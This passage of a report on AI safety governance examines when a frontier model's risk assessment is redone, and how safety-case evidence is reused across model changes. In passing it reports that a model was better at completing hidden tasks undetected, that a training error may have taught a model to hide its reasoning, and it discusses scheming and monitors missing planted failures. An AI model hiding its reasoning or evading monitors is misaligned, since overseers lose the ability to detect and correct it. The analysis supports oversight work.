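The trigger does work when the jump in capability is large and obvious. Mythos Preview was far stronger than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published a separate risk assessment for it between the two Risk Reports. The company rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models.

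Developers also have a reason to call a gain insignificant if calling it significant would be expensive. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have required very costly protections or a pause. An extra analysis costs much less, so the temptation should be weaker now.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers

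The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to incremental updates that are unexpectedly capable, and to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. A deployment change is significant if the existing reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

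That is close to the auditor's question about Heron 2, and it can catch changes that don't alter the weights. But someone at OpenAI has to ask the question each time, and they can only discover that an update is unexpectedly capable if someone tests it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This requirement applies until Google retires the model or releases a more capable one. The rule would have covered Heron 3 if the developer had treated it as a major improvement. It would probably not have covered the looser classifiers, since they did not make Heron 2 more capable.

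Neither company's framework requires it to reassess an unchanged model after a set number of months. If outsiders find better ways to elicit the model's capabilities, its safety margin could therefore shrink with no scheduled check to detect it. Anthropic's fixed interval is an advantage here, even if six months is long.

### Legal duties to update

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to combining all four triggers. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed must write a Model Report explaining why the company considers the model's risks acceptable.

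The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further training, new tools, changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, near misses and better evaluation methods. An incident involving a similar model can be enough. If the company itself changes the model, it has to finish updating the report before offering the changed version.

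Under these rules, the university group's 63% result would probably require an update to the report on Heron 2, because it undermines the claim that the model is below the danger level. Loosening the classifiers would also require an update if the explanation depended on how much they blocked.

The code also requires companies to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if, for example, the model hasn't changed in a relevant way or they will release a more capable one within a month. A developer with frequent releases could often use the second exemption, but it would still have to write a full report on each new model. The main loss would be information about older models that customers still use.

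California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The same problem of small steps could still arise, because a developer could compare each version only with the one before. A change to the classifiers alone might not count as modifying the model.

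SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Williams and Freund consider the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what the state expects in these summaries. The summaries are due up to twice as often as Risk Reports, which suits models that only the developer's staff can use.

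The law sets much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But reporting an incident doesn't oblige them to repeat the assessment that failed to predict it.

New York's RAISE Act, in the amended form due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach to new and substantially modified models. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under both laws, the developer's own definition of a substantial modification will largely determine how often it has to publish a new report. An auditor checking whether a change to a model required a new report should read that definition first.

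### Assessing a company over a period

Some risks don't come from any single model. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models become able to replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic judges the second condition by comparing the current pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, which can't be done by testing one release.

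METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on AI agents inside four companies, published in May 2026, is an example of assessment by period. It covered one month in February and March, and new models didn't affect the choice of dates. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out between that month and publication, but how the companies controlled and monitored their agents probably changed less than the models did.

This kind of assessment also has gaps. A dangerous model that a company first used in April would have fallen outside the month, and a company that knows the dates in advance could be more careful during that period. METR's report was a single study, so it did not commit anyone to repeating the work after a set time.

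Evaluators who work continuously inside a company could notice changes between reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. He proposes making them one of five elements of a law on frontier AI, alongside requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review before Anthropic announced this arrangement and did not have such access. Embedded evaluators could find problems sooner, such as filters that have been off for months. Outsiders would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their findings without waiting for the next Risk Report.

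None of these rules covers the pharmacies' own system prompt or customer records, so the chain needs its own triggers. It could repeat the safeguard tests when the developer announces a change, when its monitoring raises an alarm, when someone publishes a jailbreak that works on Heron, and every three months regardless. It should compare each test's results with the March results as well as with those of the previous test. Otherwise, a refusal rate that falls by one point each quarter might never look like a problem.

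## Updating a safety argument without starting again

When Heron 3 triggers a new assessment, the developer may not have to repeat everything it did in March. Some of the old evidence depends on the weights, some on the classifiers and some on neither. If the developer wrote down these dependencies in March, it can look up which tests the new release affects. Otherwise it has to repeat all the tests or guess which ones are affected.

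### Dividing the argument into parts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for safety cases. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model can't write working cyberattacks". Evidence includes test results and other data, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A broad claim rests on several narrower ones, forming a tree with the evidence at the bottom. After a change, engineers start from the evidence it affects and work up to the claims that rest on that evidence.

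How engineers divide the claims in a safety case determines how much work a change will take. *The missing link* (2021) presents a safety case for the software that recognises objects around a self-driving car, which engineers may retrain often. Its claims follow from the recognition task, whichever version of the software performs it. After retraining, engineers recalculate the numerical bounds for the new version on the same test data, and a program can update the bounds higher up the tree. Heron's safety case could work similarly. The laboratory questions and the 60% danger level don't depend on Heron 2, so the developer can reuse them for Heron 3.

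Change-impact analysis means working out what a change affects. According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), developers traditionally do it by hand. They check whether the evidence still supports its claims, whether the argument reflects any new safety requirements, and whether the logic still holds. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a maker of industrial control systems whose engineers work on a codebase of more than a million lines and analyse every change before making it. The forms they fill in for this become part of the safety case that an outside assessor sees.

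Software can do some of the updating. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that compares the old and new systems, follows the links from the changed parts into the safety case, and marks each element "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that attaches searchable tags to the argument and turns each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula, so that a query can find evidence that a change has invalidated. The paper demonstrates the method on the emergency brake of a factory vehicle.

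### How a dynamic safety case works

A dynamic safety case is one that its owners keep linked to the running system and revise as the system changes. The idea came from aviation, where, as *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) recounts, researchers proposed connecting safety monitoring to changes in the argument. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) adapted it to frontier AI. Lee and colleagues describe their proposal as a partly automated system for revising a safety case over time, which they demonstrated on an argument about cyber capabilities. Applied to Heron 2, the method would go roughly as follows:

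1. The developer writes the safety case as separate claims and links each one to its evidence and to the parts of the system it describes.
2. It gives each claim a measurable indicator and a limit. For the safeguards, this could be the share of attacks blocked in a weekly automated test, with a limit of 95%.
3. Software compares the indicators with their limits and the safety case with the current system. If the evidence comes from version 4 of a classifier and version 5 is now running, the software flags the mismatch.
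4. After a flag, or before a planned change, an impact analysis traces which other claims depend on the affected part.
5. People decide whether to repeat a test, rewrite a claim or restrict the model, and they record the decision in the safety case.

The indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim is false if its indicator crosses its limit, but can also be false while the indicator is within its limit. The standard therefore doesn't let companies rely only on counts of past accidents. They also need indicators that give early warning, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. When one crosses its limit, the company might lower the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or ground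 the whole fleet.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators of how well the other indicators work. One would record every loss that happened without warning. Anthropic's hacking incidents would have counted, since its audits had given no warning of them.

Later work has extended the method. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates, including one for systems that change continuously, and illustrate their approach with an AI system for evaluating government tenders. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses operational data to adjust confidence in a claim. In *ACCESS* (2024), automatic checks report whether parts of the safety case still hold but never take control of the system. No developer is known to have used a dynamic safety case on a released frontier model.

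Some safety claims have no good live indicator. A developer can measure every day how many attacks its classifiers block, but it can't tell from ordinary traffic whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. The indicator for that claim has to be a repeated capability test, so the method saves less work.

### What Anthropic has carried over

Anthropic has started to do something similar by hand. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview opens with the main differences from earlier models. The model was much more capable and worked more independently, and the company's monitoring and alignment tests had improved.

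Anthropic had seen no sign of dangerous hidden goals in its earlier models after release, and it took this as evidence that its training process tends not to produce such goals. It reused this argument for Mythos Preview but gave it less weight, because the gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases. That is sensible, although Anthropic does not say how much less weight it gave the argument. It also warned that the new assessment "does not trivially extend" to similar later models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning.

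The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 goes further and updates the August Risk Report's misalignment argument claim by claim:

| Claims in the August report | Anthropic's conclusion for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Claim 1: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Not significantly weaker, based on new tests |
| Claim 2: known misalignment should cause little harm | Unchanged, based on new tests |
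| Claims 3 and 4 | One supporting point under each is slightly weaker, because staff had used the model less |
| Claims 5 to 8, and the assessments of specific routes to harm | No update needed |

Claim 1 needed the most work. On one test of completing hidden tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the claim partly because it had upgraded its main monitoring system from Opus 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.8. A claim about what the model can do now depends partly on the monitor, so if Anthropic switched to a weaker monitor, it would have to recheck Claim 1 even if Mythos 5.1 had not changed.

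Anthropic covers Claims 5 to 8 in one sentence and doesn't describe what it checked. It may well be right, but an outsider can't tell whether it reviewed the claims carefully or relied on an assumption.

This kind of update is only possible if the original argument has clear parts. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic set out its misalignment argument more formally than its arguments about automated research and chemical and biological weapons. For weapons, the system card reports new tests and a new overall judgment. Anthropic may skip labour-intensive work, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that don't advance the frontier.

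The card also uses evidence from another model, Opus 4.8. At launch, most interfaces sent flagged cybersecurity requests to that model, as with Fable 5. The classifiers that flag these requests fired consistently in all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic relied on Opus 4.8's cyber results instead of reporting separate ones for Fable 5.1. This saved a round of testing, but it works only as long as the classifiers keep catching those requests.

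### Three changes to Heron 2

Suppose that the March safety case for Heron 2 makes three claims:

- Capability: the weights can't help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. Testers measured this with web search on and the safeguards off.
- Safeguards: the protections stop at least 95% of attempts to get such help.
- Monitoring: a second model, which reads finished conversations, catches at least 90% of the failures that staff plant in them.

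All the durations here are invented. Full tests of the three claims take 15, 10 and 5 working days, and quick checks take 2, 1 and 1. Designing the tests and writing the argument took another 30 days, so the first assessment took 60. After each change, the developer spends 2 days on the impact analysis and on revising the text.

| Change | Capability | Safeguards | Monitoring | Total, with analysis |
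|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights (Heron 3) | Full retest, 15 days | Full retest, 10 days | Quick check, 1 day | 28 days |
| Looser classifiers only | Reuse | Full retest, 10 days | Quick check, 1 day | 13 days |
| Web search added to the product | Quick check, 2 days | Full retest, 10 days | Full retest, 5 days | 19 days |

With new weights, the developer finishes in less than half the original time, but nearly all of that saving comes from reusing the design and the text. It still needs 26 of the 30 days of testing, so a well-organised safety case does little to shorten the testing of a new model.

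The looser classifiers don't affect the capability result, because testers obtained it with the safeguards off. The monitor needs a quick check because it will now receive conversations that the old classifiers would have blocked.

Adding web search needs only a quick capability check because the March testers had already given Heron 2 a search tool. The safeguards need a full retest because a user might now assemble dangerous instructions from several harmless-looking searches. The monitor has never read search requests, so it also needs a full retest. If the developer added a tool more powerful than any the testers had used, it would also have to repeat the full capability test, and the total would rise to 32 days.

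A capability result therefore stays valid longer if the model was tested with more tools than the product has. The safeguards need a full retest in every row, so their tests are the best ones to automate.

A quick check can also be wrong. Suppose staff plant 50 failures in Heron 3's conversations and order a full retest if the monitor misses nine or more. They have a 6% chance of ordering an unnecessary retest if the monitor still catches 90% of failures, and a 31% chance of overlooking the decline if its detection rate has fallen to 80%. A developer whose new model is better at hiding its actions, as Mythos 5.1 was on one test, should go straight to the full retest.

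### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal way to avoid repeating a whole review when a medical device changes. Under a predetermined change control plan, the agency approves certain future changes to a device when it authorises the device itself. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, though some other changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

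According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making and testing them, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is an example of this. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that Fibresolve's makers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

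Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. *Update Opacity* (2026) contrasts changes set out in advance with those that can require a new assessment, such as turning an advisory tool into one that makes the decision itself.

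Frontier models meet some of the conditions that make these plans work:

| Condition | Does a frontier model meet it? |
|---|---|
| A narrow, stated use | No, though a product built on it may |
| Changes described in advance | Yes for many classifier updates, no for most new weights |
| Fixed tests with pass marks | Partly, because many tests saturate |
| Comparison with the previous version | Yes, while both are available |
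| A plan approved by an outside body | Not at present |

New weights are the hardest change to plan for. Fibresolve's makers knew what the retrained version was supposed to do, whereas developers discover many of a frontier model's capabilities only after training, as Lee and colleagues point out. A medical update passes if it is at least as accurate as the old version, but a frontier model that outperforms its predecessor on a laboratory test may be more dangerous. A plan for Heron would therefore need an upper limit on dangerous skills as well as a lower limit on blocked attacks.

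Plans would suit classifier updates much better. The developer could have agreed in March that it was allowed to loosen Heron 2's classifiers if the new version still stopped 95% of the attacks in both a fixed set and a new set written by outsiders. It would then have run both tests before the May change reached the pharmacies.

The FDA has not settled how to treat generative AI, including chatbots. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the discussion paper received hundreds of comments.

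### Hidden interactions

Critics of reusing evidence can argue that the parts of an AI system are less separate than they appear in a diagram of claims. For example, the first stage of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards is a probe, a small program that looks for signs of hacking in the model's internal activity as it works. New weights can change that activity, so testing the probe on the old model can't show that it will work on the new one.

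Models can also share a fault. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the scoring software access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. This could have taught the model to hide what it was thinking. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so comparing Mythos Preview with those models might not have revealed the error's effects.

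An assumption about the safeguards can be wrong for even longer. The Next Web reports that the gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters for contractors lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 during that time. Anyone who carried over the claim that the filters covered all traffic would have repeated the mistake with each release.

Small risks of error also add up. If each decision to reuse a result has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that six in a row are right is about 74%. With one decision per release and a release every 70 days, six decisions take about 14 months.

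Developers can limit how much they rely on evidence from earlier releases. They can test the complete system briefly at every release and set a date after which they must repeat every test in full. They could also recheck one randomly chosen reused result each time, which would show how often they are wrong to judge that old results still hold. The brief tests should target particular dangers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that such tests can find problems that overall scores miss, and proposes that companies using a model block an update until it passes them. The pharmacies could do this before moving to Heron 3.

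Repeating everything isn't necessarily safer, because testers do worse work when they are short of time, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. Spending ten days testing the safeguards carefully may be more useful than rushing through all three claims.

### Developers judging their own changes

The other main objection is that the developer decides which claims a change affects and has a commercial reason to find few. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before any change takes place, but nobody outside Anthropic had to agree that Claims 5 to 8 needed no update.

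Outsiders can check an update faster than they can check a whole safety case. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release, and also used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and its research on previous models. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR said it was not verifying whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds, so its review gave a second opinion on capability and did not approve the update as a whole.

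Reviewers can reuse evidence too. In its updated review of the February report, METR drew on material from its previous review, including Anthropic's answers to its questions and passages missing from the public version. A new reviewer would have had to ask for all of this again. But a reviewer who returns every few months may repeat its own mistakes, so it helps to bring in someone new occasionally.

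Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) accepts much of the objection. It suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must provide safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. It also allows one analysis to cover a broad category of models, so that not every release needs its own. That would save a lot of work, but someone independent would have to decide whether a new model belonged in the category.

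Developers can reduce their own discretion by stating in advance what would invalidate an argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to deceive its developers and pursue its own goals. The reviewers worried most that developers are trying to build some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. They recommend that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and that reviewers ask how long it will remain valid and why. If Heron 2's developer had written in March that any loosening of the classifiers would invalidate the figure of 97 in 100, the auditor would only have to check the change log to know that the figure no longer applied.
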